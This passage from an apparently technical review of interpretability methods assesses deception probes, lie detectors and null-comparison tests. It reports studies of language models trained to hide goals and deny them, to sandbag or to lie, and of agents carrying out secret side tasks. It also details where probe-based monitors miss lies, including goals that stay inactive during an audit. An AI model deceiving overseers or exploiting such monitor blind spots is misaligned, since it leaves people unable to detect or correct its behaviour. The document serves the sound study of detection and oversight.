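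Armstrong and Mindermann proved that choosing the simplest description of an agent's behaviour doesn't identify its goals. Two minus signs turn the rational agent, which maximises a reward, into the anti-rational one, which minimises the negative of that reward. The policy follower needs no reward. All three descriptions are therefore about as short as the shortest description of the behaviour, while a realistic account of a person, with actual preferences and a list of biases, is probably longer. An observer has to add assumptions about how rational the agent is, and can't get them from its behaviour.

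The theorem concerns behaviour alone, so activations could provide further evidence. A network that computes a value for each option differs internally from one that stores a list of actions, and a probe might find those values. But reversing the labels turns a probe for R into a probe for −R, so the probe can't rule out the anti-rational description, in which the network minimises −R. Most of us would still reject that description because of what we mean by "wanting" something.

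Errors in the assumed form of rationality can also distort the inferred reward. In 2024 Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate concluded that very mild errors in the assumptions can lead to very large errors in the reward. For example, suppose an agent discounts a reward by half for each step of delay. It chooses a reward of 1 now over a reward of 1.8 one step later, because the later one is worth only 0.9 after discounting. An analyst who assumes a discount of only 10% per step will conclude that the later reward is less than 1/0.9, or about 1.11. The choice is consistent with the wrong assumption, so the analyst gets no warning. A probe trained on labels inferred this way would learn the analyst's error.

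### Games with a known reward

Even in games, where researchers set the reward themselves, an agent may learn a different goal from the one they rewarded. In 2022 Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on levels of a platform game in which a coin always lay at the far right. When they moved the coin, the agent often ignored it and ran to the end of the level. This was another case of aliasing, so a goal probe trained on those levels couldn't have distinguished "get the coin" from "go right".

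Plans are easier to label, because an analyst can compare a predicted plan with the agent's next moves. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Bush and colleagues probed an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. For each square, linear probes predicted which side the agent would next enter from and which way it would push a box off. Adding the probes' vectors to the activations could make the agent follow a different route. This is good evidence that the agent uses these representations as a plan, but it doesn't identify the goal, because an agent that valued boxes on targets and one that valued finishing the level could have the same plan.

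Evidence from games is weaker for language models. *The Secret Agenda* (2025) found that adjusting learned components of the activations that automatic labelling had linked to deception did not prevent clear strategic lying in a game. The labels may have been poor, or the deception may have depended on many components together. Other components showed some patterns that separated a model's responses in an insider-trading scenario.

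### How deception probes learn

Deception is the best-tested case in language models. In 2025 Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research trained deception probes on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* reuses their design and describes it in detail:

1. The system prompt tells the model to be either honest or deceptive.
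2. The user asks for a fact.
3. The researchers insert the same true statement as the reply in both cases, without its last five words, so that it could still end truthfully or falsely.
4. A logistic regression probe learns to tell the two cases apart from the activations on the unfinished reply.

This training set contains no lies. Each example is labeled by its system prompt, so "intends to deceive" has the same labels as "has an instruction to deceive", "is playing a deceptive character" and "is in a conversation about deception".

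Even so, the probes transferred well to other settings, such as a model concealing insider trading or deliberately underperforming on a safety test, where Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported AUROCs between 0.96 and 0.999. This makes it unlikely that the probes had learned only the wording of the training prompts. The researchers also reported that the probes caught at least 96% of deceptive responses at a threshold meant to allow false alarms on 1% of ordinary chats. However, Cooney found that the released code set this threshold from individual token scores pooled across all the chats, although the probe classifies each response by its average score. Correcting this lowered the detection rate to 73.2%.

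The tests also differ in what makes an answer deceptive. In one set of 27 scenarios, the honest and deceptive versions have the same questions and answers, and differ only in the background information in the system prompt that makes the answer a lie. In another set of 371 scenarios, only the answer differs. A probe could succeed on the first set by detecting the situation described in the prompt, and on the second by detecting a false statement, without detecting an intention in either case.

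### Sarcasm, recital and role-play

Gupta and colleagues tested two of the Apollo probes on tasks in which the model wasn't trying to fool anyone. One probe was trained on the instructed pairs described above, and the other on scenarios in which the model plays a character with a reason to lie.

| Honest task | Responses wrongly flagged as deceptive |
|---|---|
| Sarcasm, a "wrong answers only" game, counterfactuals, reciting a lie as an actor | 87–100% for both probes |
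| Speaking as a medieval peasant | 4% for the instructed-pairs probe, 96% for the role-play probe |
| Speaking as an alien, paraphrasing a lie, translating a lie | Below 36% for both probes |

The recital, paraphrase and translation tasks all involve a deceptive line. In recital, the model plays a student and gives a false excuse in the first person. In the other two tasks, it works on someone else's dialogue. The probes flag the three tasks at different rates, so they can't simply be detecting deceptive content. They may be responding to the model speaking as a liar, whether or not anyone could be deceived.

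These percentages depend on the threshold. A probe could flag nearly all sarcasm and still give real lies higher scores, in which case a higher threshold would help. Gupta and colleagues also limit their conclusion to the probes they tested. Still, the results are strong evidence that a positive score from these probes doesn't by itself indicate an intention to deceive.

In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues tried to separate lying from things that usually accompany it. They collected 8,916 answers from three models, which spoke sometimes as the ordinary assistant and sometimes as one of 15 characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther. They first scored each answer under the prompt that had produced it. A probe can do well on this test by recognizing the prompt, so they then put both the true and the false answers under the same character's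 prompt.

They also built three tests in which truth conflicts with another property:

- **Likelihood:** earlier examples reward wrong answers, so the model finds the false answer more probable.
- **Persona belief:** the prompt describes a character who privately believes something false, such as that 7 × 6 = 13.
- **Compliance:** the prompt asks for an answer in square brackets. The correct answer appears in round brackets and the wrong one in square brackets.

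The table gives AUROCs for ranking true answers above false ones in Llama 3.3 70B.

| What the probe learned from | Original prompts | Same persona prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest (Goldowsky-Dill) | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Role-play with a reason to lie (Goldowsky-Dill) | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
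| Answers to "did you lie?" (Cooney) | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Statements plus instructed wrong answers (new probe) | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

On the compliance test, all four of the earlier probes in the table mostly ranked the wrong answer as more truthful. They seem to have learned to associate honesty with following instructions, since the two usually go together in their training data. von Klinski and colleagues trained their own probe partly on prompts that tell the model to answer incorrectly, so that truth and compliance conflict. As they acknowledge, this makes its perfect scores on the three tests unsurprising. Its score of 0.976 on the characters is more impressive. Other confounds probably remain. On Gemma 4, Cooney's probe was nearly perfect on all three conflict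 tests but scored only 0.171 when the answers shared a persona prompt.

The two groups of researchers disagree about whether a false statement made in character is a lie. Gupta and colleagues count it as honest because the model isn't trying to mislead anyone. Von Klinski and colleagues count it as a lie because it contradicts what the model says as the ordinary assistant and could still misinform a user. A probe that fully satisfied one definition would misclassify these statements under the other, so a claim that a probe "detects lying" means little until the analyst chooses a definition.

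### Lies without an instruction

When a prompt orders a model to lie, a probe can do well by detecting the order. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) compared instructed deception with spontaneous deception, in which Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct was given only an incentive to deceive. Probes trained and tested on instructed deception had a balanced accuracy (the average of accuracy on honest and deceptive cases) of 1.000 when they used the tokens of the response, compared with 0.934 for spontaneous deception. At the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything, balanced accuracy for spontaneous deception was only 0.530, close to chance.

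Noisy labels can't fully explain the drop, because accuracy with the same labels was 0.934 later in the text. The model may not yet have decided to deceive, or its decision may have taken a form that a linear probe couldn't extract. Luikham's steering results are a reason not to dismiss the second possibility. Steering with a difference-of-means direction, computed at that same position from the spontaneous cases, turned 86.2% of the spontaneous fabrications honest, compared with 35% for random directions. But there were few scenarios, and a direction that can suppress lying isn't necessarily one that the model uses when it decides to lie.

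Probes also transferred better from spontaneous to instructed deception than the reverse. Accuracy was 98.0% in the first direction and at most 89.3% in the second. A probe trained on instructed cases to distinguish fabrication, omission and honesty recognized only 16.4% of spontaneous fabrications, compared with 92.5% for one trained on spontaneous cases. A monitor trained only on instructed lies could therefore miss many spontaneous ones, which are the lies that matter in use.

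Cooney found a larger drop between prompted and trained lies. Median balanced accuracy fell from 0.85 to 0.52 for the Apollo-style probe and from 0.81 to 0.65 for the "did you lie?" probe. These figures depend on a fixed threshold, but AUROC, which doesn't, also fell, to 0.75 for both probes. To check whether training was responsible, Cooney prompted ordinary models to behave like the trained models that secretly assume a user's gender. The Apollo-style probe did poorly there too, so it seems to be bad at detecting this kind of lie whether the model was prompted or trained to tell it. The "did you lie?" probe still reached 0.85, which suggests that training caused its decline.

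### Models with hidden goals

*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) reports the best results so far and avoids having to define intent. The probes target "knowing falsehoods", statements that the model believes to be false. The paper counts a model as believing something if the conversation clearly establishes it, if the model says it when nothing pushes it to say otherwise, or if the model had to learn it to do well in training.

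The FIBS dataset has 163,016 conversations from 28 sources. In nearly all of them, the text shows whether the final statement is false. For example, an assistant gives a wrong answer and then says "Yes" when the user asks whether it answered accurately. Such examples are easy to label without knowing anything about the model. The question was whether probes trained on them would also detect falsehoods that a reader couldn't identify from the conversation.

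The largest probe is a small transformer that uses six layers and every token of the final exchange. To test a statement, the researchers usually append a question such as "Did you respond truthfully?" and score the conversation twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No". Subtracting one score from the other removes any bias that the conversation adds equally to both, such as a general reaction to a suspicious topic.

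The researchers tested eight models, each trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny having it. Seven came from Cooney. They asked each model about its own goal, so that a denial was a lie, and about the other models' goals, so that a denial was true. They removed the model's written reasoning before computing the activations. Their baseline was "self-report", which measures how strongly the model favours admitting a lie over denying it when asked whether it was truthful.

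| Hidden behaviour | Probe AUROC | Self-report AUROC | Lies the probe caught at 2% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promotes a fictional company, Bird Labs | 1.00 | 0.99 | 94% |
| Deflects requests that could harm animals | 0.94 | 0.92 | 50% |
| Flatters apparent Anthropic researchers | 0.91 | 0.85 | 42% |
| Invents citations | 0.91 | 0.86 | 37% |
| Promotes itself | 0.90 | 0.91 | 17% |
| Assumes the user is male | 0.83 | 0.96 | 25% |
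| Assumes the user is female | 0.81 | 0.97 | 48% |
| Underperforms on maths in English | 0.63 | 0.72 | 5% |

The AUROCs are mostly high, but at a 2% false-alarm rate the probe missed at least half of the lies in seven of the eight models. It also did no better overall than self-report, which had a median AUROC of 0.913, compared with 0.908 for the probe. Anyone who could see the probabilities the model assigned to its answers could therefore have obtained the information without a probe.

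Several simpler explanations don't fit the results. In one comparison, two models denied having the same goal, but only one of them had it. The probe separated the two sets of denials with an AUROC of 0.995. The topic and the act of denying can't explain this result because both models shared them, but the difference between the models' weights might. Comparing true and false denials within each model rules out a general difference in weights, but not a reaction to topics on which that model had trained heavily.

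Bird Labs tests this remaining explanation. The model recommends the company only when the system prompt says the user is an enterprise customer, and it behaves like the original model for free users. It should be about equally familiar with Bird Labs in both cases, because the weights and questions are the same. Yet the AUROC fell from 0.997 for enterprise users to 0.745 for free users, and the share of denials that the probe flagged fell from 94% to 2%. Most of the signal must therefore depend on whether the goal is active. The 0.745 suggests that familiarity, or something like it, may account for some of the signal.

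It is less certain that the probe detects the model's belief that its denial is false. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained the Bird Labs model to imitate a copy whose prompt stated the goal and included an instruction to deny it. The trained model may have acquired the internal state of a model instructed to conceal something, which would make the experiment closer to prompted lying than it looks. Goals that arise by accident in ordinary training might leave different traces.

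The result for the maths model is hard to interpret. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model may not believe it has the goal when nothing in the conversation brings the goal up. When they put an example of its bad maths earlier in the conversation, the probe's AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.93. An activation oracle also did worst on this model. But the researchers had kept only lies in which the model's reasoning revealed the goal before the denial, which conflicts with their suggestion. The added example also exposes the wrong answer in the text. And if a low score is taken to mean that the model doesn't hold the belief, it can't also count as evidence that the probe failed.

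Two other tests rule out fewer alternative explanations. In one, models developed in China answered politically sensitive questions, and all four types of probe scored at least 0.98 on models with 9 billion or more parameters. Another language model labeled the answers by reading them, so a reader with the right knowledge could detect the falsehoods from the text. In the other test, a hint pushed a model away from an answer it had given ten times out of ten, and the model then said it would have given its new answer without the hint. If most of the original answers were correct, a probe could succeed by detecting wrong answers.

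The probes also monitored agents that had a secret side task in their system prompt, such as transferring money to a stranger. On one benchmark, the best probe reached an AUROC of 0.987, against 0.977 for the best monitor that read only the agent's actions. The negative examples included steps from before the agent started the side task, when the instruction was already in its prompt. The reported step counts imply that a probe that detected only the instruction would score about 0.81 to 0.85 on the three largest models. The successful probes must therefore have detected something about carrying out the task, though much of that signal may have come from the agent's visible actions.

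### When good prediction is enough

One reply is that a monitor only needs to predict well. Cooney calls this the "weak hope" for lie detectors, which can help an audit even if they detect general misbehaviour or some other correlate of lying. A monitor that catches harmful actions is useful whether or not the model intended them.

The reply works if the monitor is used on the same kinds of cases researchers tested it on, if they set its threshold on realistic data, and if someone can check its alerts. A small change in the threshold can greatly change how many deceptive runs a probe catches. In *AgentDecept*, the falsification probe caught 56.8% of deceptive runs when the researchers allowed false alarms on 2% of neutral turns, three times as many as when they allowed 1%. Suppose a probe catches 57% of deceptive runs and falsely flags 2% of honest ones, and that one run in 1,000 is deceptive.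 Out of 100,000 runs, it would flag 57 deceptive and 1,998 honest runs, so about one alert in 36 would be real. That may be acceptable if an alert triggers a quick second check, but not if it shuts down the agent.

A probe that works well in one setting may not work well in another. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026) used a linear lie detector to decide which training answers should go to a more reliable but expensive reviewer. With a detector that caught 99% of lies, the rate of undetected deception after training was 34% for a model with 1 billion parameters and 14% for one with 405 billion. This use of the detector didn't require any claim about intent. But when the detector was trained on a different dataset, its false-alarm rate could rise to impractical levels.

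People want to know a model's intentions largely because intentions predict what it will do elsewhere. Cooney's "strong hope" is that a lie detector could support confident claims about a model's beliefs in a safety argument, such as that there is at least a 95% chance the model doesn't believe it has a certain goal. To make such a claim, researchers must know how often the detector misses lies, which they can measure only on models whose beliefs they have established some other way. The test therefore includes only lies that at least one method can already detect, and the detector may miss better-hidden lies more often than it missed the lies in the test. Cooney also points out that a model may have a goal without being aware enough of it to report it, so even a correct claim about the model's beliefs wouldn't rule out the goal.

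A goal may also be inactive during the test. An auditor who questioned the Bird Labs model as a free user would get a denial and a low probe score. The same model recommended Bird Labs in 158 of 159 answers to enterprise customers who asked about the specialized chips the company rents out.

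## How can a finding be tested against a model that lacks the property?

The Bird Labs results were informative partly because the researchers could also run their probe where the hidden goal was absent or inactive. Analysts can test other findings in a similar way with a null comparison, in which they repeat the whole analysis on a case known to lack the property, or with scrambled labels, and check whether the finding disappears.

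### The dead salmon

A famous null comparison comes from brain imaging. In *Neural Correlates of Interspecies Perspective Taking in the Post-Mortem Atlantic Salmon*, Bennett, Baird and colleagues put a dead salmon in a scanner, showed it 48 photographs of people in social situations, and asked it what each person was feeling. They then looked for voxels, the small volumes that make up a scan, where the signal differed between photographs and rest. At a threshold of p < 0.001, a cluster in the salmon's brain cavity and a smaller one in its spinal column seemed to respond to the photographs.

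A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there is no real effect. A typical scan has about 130,000 voxels, so a threshold of p < 0.001 alone would let through about 130 false positives. When Bennett and colleagues corrected for the number of tests, no voxels remained significant, even at much looser thresholds.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* uses "dead salmon" for any analysis that returns an explanation for a system known to lack the relevant mechanism. In its opening example, a probe predicted the sentiment of film reviews from a version of BERT with random weights. The researchers also correlated sentiment with the main directions of variation in each layer, and many of these correlations had p-values below 0.05. A correction for multiple tests would remove them, as it did in the brain-scan study of a dead salmon. It wouldn't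 help when a probe predicts the label from a random network well above chance.

A probe can detect sentiment in a random network because the network still receives the text. It gives each word an arbitrary vector, and its random layers scramble these vectors without erasing the differences between them. The average activation for a review is therefore a rough record of its words, and a probe can learn that "awful" usually appears in negative reviews. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) offers a similar explanation for the results of a search for meaningful features in random versions of three language models. Scores averaged 0.60 to 0.68 for the random versions and 0.76 to 0.84 for the trained models, where guessing gives 0.5.

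### Four kinds of failure

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes four failures that people often lump together as "fragility".

| Failure | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation error | The result depends on the sample or random seed, or is a lucky one among many tests | The salmon's active voxels |
| Misspecification | Even the best explanation of the allowed kind fits poorly | A linear probe for black and white pieces in Othello-GPT |
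| Non-identifiability | Several incompatible explanations fit equally well | "True answer" and "prescribed answer" when a model talks only to allies |
| Mismatch between measurement and claim | The analyst measures one thing and makes a claim about another | Treating a decodable property as one that the network computes |

Standard statistics can handle estimation error, and null comparisons catch many mismatches. Neither resolves non-identifiability, because explanations that fit equally well usually pass or fail these tests together. On the ally trials of the ally–rival game, for example, probes for the true answer and the prescribed answer must get the same p-value.

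### Testing against random networks

The paper turns the comparison with random networks into a statistical test:

1. Run the analysis on the trained network and record the score.
2. Make B networks with the same architecture and fresh random weights.
3. Repeat the analysis on each of them, including the training of the probe.
4. Compute the p-value:

p = (1 + number of null scores at least as high as the trained network's) / (B + 1)

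The 1 in the numerator counts the trained network itself. If training made no difference, its score would be another draw from the null distribution, and it would have a 1 in B + 1 chance of ranking first. Without the added 1, a network that outscored every null would get a p-value of zero, which no finite number of comparisons can justify. *Permutation p-values should never be zero* (2016) finds that much published software makes this mistake.

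With B = 20 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048. The p-value is below 0.05 only if the trained network scores higher than all 20, because even one random network that matches or exceeds its score raises the p-value to 2/21, or 0.095. With B = 100, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101, or 0.0099. The p-value then stays below 0.05 if four random networks match or exceed the trained network's score (5/101 = 0.0495), but not if five do (6/101 = 0.059).

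The number of random networks, B, limits what an analyst can conclude after testing many layers. If an analyst tests 12 layers and corrects for this by dividing the 0.05 threshold by 12, no layer can pass with fewer than 239 random networks. The analyst can use fewer by taking the best layer's score from every network, trained or random, and running one test on those scores. The random networks then have as many chances as the trained one to score high by luck.

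Beating a typical null case is much weaker evidence than a low p-value. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) compares layers selected by its method with random windows of the same width. For the small model Pythia-70M, it counts all 17 comparisons as beating the null, with a median advantage of 1.8 to 1, although none had a p-value below 0.05.

### Three probing results, retested

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies the test to three probing tasks, with 100 random networks each time.

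The first is sentiment in BERT, tested on 1,000 sentences from film reviews. Probes on every layer of the trained model clearly beat guessing, but at no layer were their results statistically distinguishable from those on the random networks. If the threshold was 0.05, at least five of the 100 random networks must have matched or beaten the trained one at each layer. The trained model's advantage tended to grow in later layers, though, and a larger dataset or a different way of combining the tokens might have shown a statistically significant difference. Detecting sentiment can take more than counting words. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), a method that used the activations of a newer model, Qwen-3B, reached an AUROC of 0.97 for sentiment, against 0.83 for a classifier that saw only words and word pairs.

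The second task, also in BERT, is part-of-speech tagging. Only the middle layers beat the random networks, and by much less than they beat a baseline that always guesses the most common tag. A probe can get many tags right just by recognizing the words, so the other layers may still contain information about grammar.

The third task is to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names, using Pythia-160M. For the embeddings, the word vectors that enter the first layer, the probe's R² (the share of the variation in the coordinates that it explains) was about 0.45. For this task the researchers kept the trained embeddings and randomized only the layers after them. Passing the embeddings through random layers reduced R² to about 0.38 by the end. R² was slightly higher with the trained layers than with random ones, and by the last layers the difference was about 25 times the typical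 variation between random networks.

That figure shows that the result is very unlikely to be luck, but not that the effect is large. If random networks all score nearly the same, even a small improvement is many standard deviations above their average. Most of what the probe could read about geography was already present in the input to the first layer.

The BERT and Pythia tests also differ in which parts of the network are random. The random BERT networks have random embeddings, so a trained layer could beat them just because training gave similar words similar vectors. But the random Pythia networks keep the trained embeddings, so only the later layers can account for an advantage. A report that a finding "beats random networks" is hard to interpret unless it states whether the embeddings were random too.

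Abdelhalim, Edinger and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Explain't*, show how much the choice of null can matter. They used BERT's word embeddings to predict the properties that people list for everyday concepts. On one dataset, the score was 0.25 for the real properties and 0.01 when they replaced the properties with random noise. When they shuffled the properties but kept their rarity and values, the score was 0.10, so a good part of the advantage over noise comes from the dataset's structure. Abdelhalim and colleagues describe the shuffled scores as nearly the same as the real ones, but 0.10 is less than half of 0.25.

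In another, more damaging test, they replaced each concept's correct category with a random one and left its other properties alone. The score fell only from 0.25 to 0.23. Since it hardly changes when the categories are wrong, it can't be good evidence that the embeddings represent categories.

### What each comparison can rule out

Random networks are only one kind of null. The others in common use keep different things fixed, so each excludes a different alternative explanation.

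| Comparison | What it keeps | What it can rule out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights throughout | Architecture, texts, labels | Any network that tells words apart would give this score | Training improved only the embeddings |
| Random layers, trained embeddings | The same, plus the embeddings | The embeddings already explain the score | The layers compute something that merely accompanies the property |
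| Shuffled labels | Activations, number of examples per label | The procedure gives high scores for any labels, for example because the analyst picked the layer on the test data | The probe reads a confound |
| Random directions | Activations, labels | Almost any direction separates the groups | The chosen direction reads a confound |
| Text-only classifier | Texts, labels | Simple patterns of words give the label away | The probe reads a subtler feature of the text |

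Shuffled labels are the weakest of these controls for most questions about beliefs and goals. In *To See or To Please* (2026), probes could tell whether a model that processes images had received a real image or noise, with a balanced accuracy of at least 0.99. When the real images were given random labels, accuracy averaged about 0.48 and never exceeded 0.53. The paper presents this as an answer to the objection that a probe could separate any two kinds of input. However, random labels split one kind of input into two groups with no systematic difference, so no probe should be able to separate them. Answering the objection would require two groups that differ in some irrelevant way, such as photographs from two different cameras.

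*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that random directions had AUROCs near 0.5 at every layer of six models, while its trained probes reached at least 0.7. The average for random directions would be 0.5 however different the two groups were, because reversing a direction turns an AUROC of a into 1 − a, and both directions are equally likely. The spread around 0.5 is more informative, and the paper reports that it was narrow. The trained direction therefore does better than an arbitrary one, but a direction for prompt formatting might too.

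Among comparisons that take little compute, a text-only classifier is often the hardest to beat. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) describes how to build one. Each prompt becomes a list of word counts, with rare words weighted more heavily than common ones, and a logistic regression predicts the label from the list. This classifier differs from a logistic regression probe only in its input. The researchers tried classifiers based on words, word pairs, short sequences of characters and prompt length, and used the best of the four as their baseline.

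*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) adopts the rule that a probe is evidence of information inside the model only to the extent that it beats both a text classifier and always guessing the most common label. This is a sensible default, but the gap can be misleadingly large or small. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) compared probes for sycophancy with a text classifier and found a gap of only 0.01 to 0.03 for Gemma and 0.03 to 0.08 for Llama. On one of the Gemma datasets the text classifier scored 0.97, so no probe could have beaten it by more than 0.03. That small gap reflects the dataset more than the model, and examples whose wording doesn't reveal the label would make a better test.

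A weak text classifier can also exaggerate the gap between it and the probe. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, a text classifier for toxicity scored 0.836 with 500 labels and 0.904 with about 5,000. Comparing a probe with the 500-label classifier would overstate what the activations add. Since the text determines the activations, a strong enough text classifier could in principle close any gap.

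### When the null itself fails

A null comparison can also make a real effect impossible to detect. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts*, documents this in a test of how far a given direction lies within a set of three "moral" directions. The test compares the direction's score with the scores of random directions drawn to match the way the activations vary. In Qwen2.5-7B, a single number in the activation accounts for 59% of the variance, so nearly every random direction points the same way. The 95th percentile of the random directions' scores was 0.92 out of 1, so hardly any real direction could have passed. In OLMo-3, which has no such extreme number, it was 0.26. Standardizing each number in the activation largely fixes the problem.

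A positive control, a case where the property is known to be present, can reveal such failures. Reblitz-Richardson left out one moral direction at a time and measured how far it lay within the others. At the position where OLMo-3 decides whether to refuse a request, these directions scored 0.40 to 0.47, below the null's 0.557. Because directions known to be moral fail the test at that position, we can't conclude anything from another direction's failure there.

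A network with random weights is a very distant comparison for most claims about beliefs and goals, because it lacks grammar and facts as well as goals. A trained model that lacks only the property in question rules out far more alternative explanations. For example, a probe can be tested on two models that deny having the same hidden goal when only one of them has it. Making such a pair takes much more work than shuffling labels.

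### What interventions add

No null comparison can show that the network uses the information a probe detects. Interventions can, but only if they change the intended property and nothing else. If an edit meant to make the subject plural also changed other things, a switch to a plural verb wouldn't show that the network uses the subject's number.

Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, measured how well interventions meet this condition. They gave BERT sentences with a missing verb, such as "the boy with the keys … the door", where it should prefer "locks" to "lock". They edited the activation to change the number of the subject ("boy"), ideally without affecting the number of the other noun ("keys"). Separate probes, trained on different sentences, then checked the edited activation for two things:

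- **Completeness** is how closely the checking probe's output matches the intended result. If the edit should make the subject plural and the probe gives "plural" a probability of 0.9, completeness is 0.9. If the edit should erase the number, the ideal output is 50:50, and an output of 80:20 has a completeness of 0.4.
- **Selectivity** is how little the checking probe's output for the other noun changes, with 1 meaning no change. This is a different quantity from the selectivity of control tasks.

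Reliability is the harmonic mean of the two, which is low if either is low. The table gives results for three methods in BERT's final layer, each at its most reliable setting.

| Method | What it does | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | Moves the activation to the other side of linear probes | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | Changes the activation to fool a small neural network probe | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
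| INLP | Removes the directions that linear probes use | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |

The ranking depends on the layer. In layers 1 to 9, FGSM and similar methods were more reliable than AlterRep, and no method was reliable in every layer. An intervention may therefore have little effect in a layer where the network uses the property, because the method works badly there.

Reliability also depends on the task and model. Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2026), in *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs*, tested these methods on more kinds of sentence. With FGSM on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, selectivity was 1.00 for several grammatical tasks and 0.05 for another. On sentences like the one about the boy and the keys, AlterRep's reliability was 0.77 for Llama but 0.49 for Pythia-70M. They also propose a method that needs no probe and directly pushes the final activation towards the desired word, which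 was more reliable on those sentences, at 0.87 and 0.89. But pushing the final activation towards "are" would make "are" more likely whether or not the model normally uses the subject's number, so the method's higher reliability is weaker evidence of what the model uses.

### Erasing a direction may not erase the information

The low completeness of INLP fits with a problem that Jiang (2026) reports in *Refit the Probe*. In a very common experiment, researchers remove a probe's direction from the activations and check whether the model gets worse at its task. They conclude that the model needs the information if performance drops a lot, and that it doesn't if performance stays the same. But when Jiang trained new probes on the altered activations, they recovered the original accuracy. In one small model that tracked whether a string contained an odd or even number of 1s, the original probe's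 accuracy was 0.987 before the removal, and a new probe's was 0.988 after it.

Suppose an activation stores the same value y twice, as (y, y), and the probe reads only the first number. Removing the probe's direction leaves (0, y). The old probe stops working, but a new one can read the second number. If the rest of the network reads only the second number, its behaviour won't change, even though that behaviour depends entirely on y.

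To remove the information more thoroughly, Jiang used INLP, which trains a probe, removes its direction, and repeats. As a control, Jiang removed the same number of random directions. Removing one direction had reduced accuracy by at most 4.9% on the odd-or-even task and a permutation-tracking task. Removing the whole set eliminated 78 to 98% of the accuracy above chance in nine of ten combinations of task and model, while removing random directions eliminated at most about 4%. The INLP experiment showed that the models mostly relied on the information, although removing only one direction would have suggested that they didn't use it.

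In many runs, new probes could still read some information after 100 removals, so the true dependence may be greater. In one exceptional run, removing 23 directions left a new linear probe near chance, but the model still solved the task. The information may have remained in a form that no linear probe can read.

Canby and colleagues check whether a property has been erased by applying a probe trained on the original activations, while Jiang trains a new probe on the altered activations. A probe trained on the original activations may give odd results on activations unlike any in its training data, and Canby and colleagues suspect that this partly explains INLP's low completeness. A new probe avoids that problem but can find traces of the property that the network doesn't use. Both checks depend on a probe, so analysts who use interventions still have to choose a probe class.

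### Two sufficient pathways

Even a perfectly clean intervention can produce results that fit several explanations. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proves this with a very small system. The input X is 0 or 1, and two internal parts, A and B, each copy it. The output Y is 1 if A or B is 1, so Y always equals X.

A common way to test an explanation is to set everything outside it to 0 and check that the output stays the same. "A produces the output" and "B produces the output" both pass, because Y still equals X when the other component is 0. "A and B together produce the output" also passes. Choosing the simplest explanation leaves A and B tied. No reasonable preference can break the tie, because swapping A and B changes nothing about the system.

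A researcher who instead asks which parts are necessary can make the opposite mistake. Switching off both A and B makes the output 0 for every input, but switching off either one alone has no effect. Someone who tests them only one at a time might therefore conclude that the system uses neither.

Setting one part to 1 when the input is 0 resolves the question:

| Experiment with X = 0 | Actual output | Prediction if only A matters | Prediction if only B matters | Prediction if both matter |
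|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Set A to 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Set B to 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Only the last explanation matches every row. Further experiments can rule out explanations but can't make a failed one fit the earlier results, so adding more kinds of intervention never weakens the test. In a large network, however, researchers don't know in advance which interventions will distinguish the explanations, and a backup pathway may operate only in some contexts.

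The experiments also don't show what X stands for. If two properties, such as being true and being expected, always occur together in the inputs, setting A to 1 has the same effect on the output whichever one A copies.

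## How far do results move when only the analyst's choices change?

A null comparison or an intervention usually tests only one specification. Jayabahu's refitted truth probes suggest how far results can move when only the wording of an instruction changes. Researchers can measure such effects more generally by keeping the network fixed and repeating the analysis under many defensible specifications.

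### Methods for varying the choices

Social scientists had a way to measure the effect of an analyst's choices before anyone probed a language model. In 1983 the economist Edward Leamer proposed extreme bounds analysis for regressions in which nobody knows which control variables to include. The analyst runs the regression with every admissible set of controls and reports the smallest and largest estimates. If both estimates have the same sign, the sign doesn't depend on which of those sets is used. Linde, Sun and Chan (2026), in *IPMAN*, point out that Leamer showed no interest in which choices led to which estimates.

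In a multiverse analysis, which psychologists and statisticians introduced in 2016, the analyst lists the reasonable options at each step, removes combinations that contradict each other, and runs the analysis on all the rest. The first example was a study of whether women's religiosity varies with their fertility over the menstrual cycle, and whether this differs between single women and women in relationships. One answer on the questionnaire covered both casual dating and having a single partner, so women who chose it could be counted as single or as in a relationship. This and a few similar choices gave 120 ways to prepare the data from the first sample. The published analysis found a significant effect, but only 7 of the 120 prepared datasets produced one.

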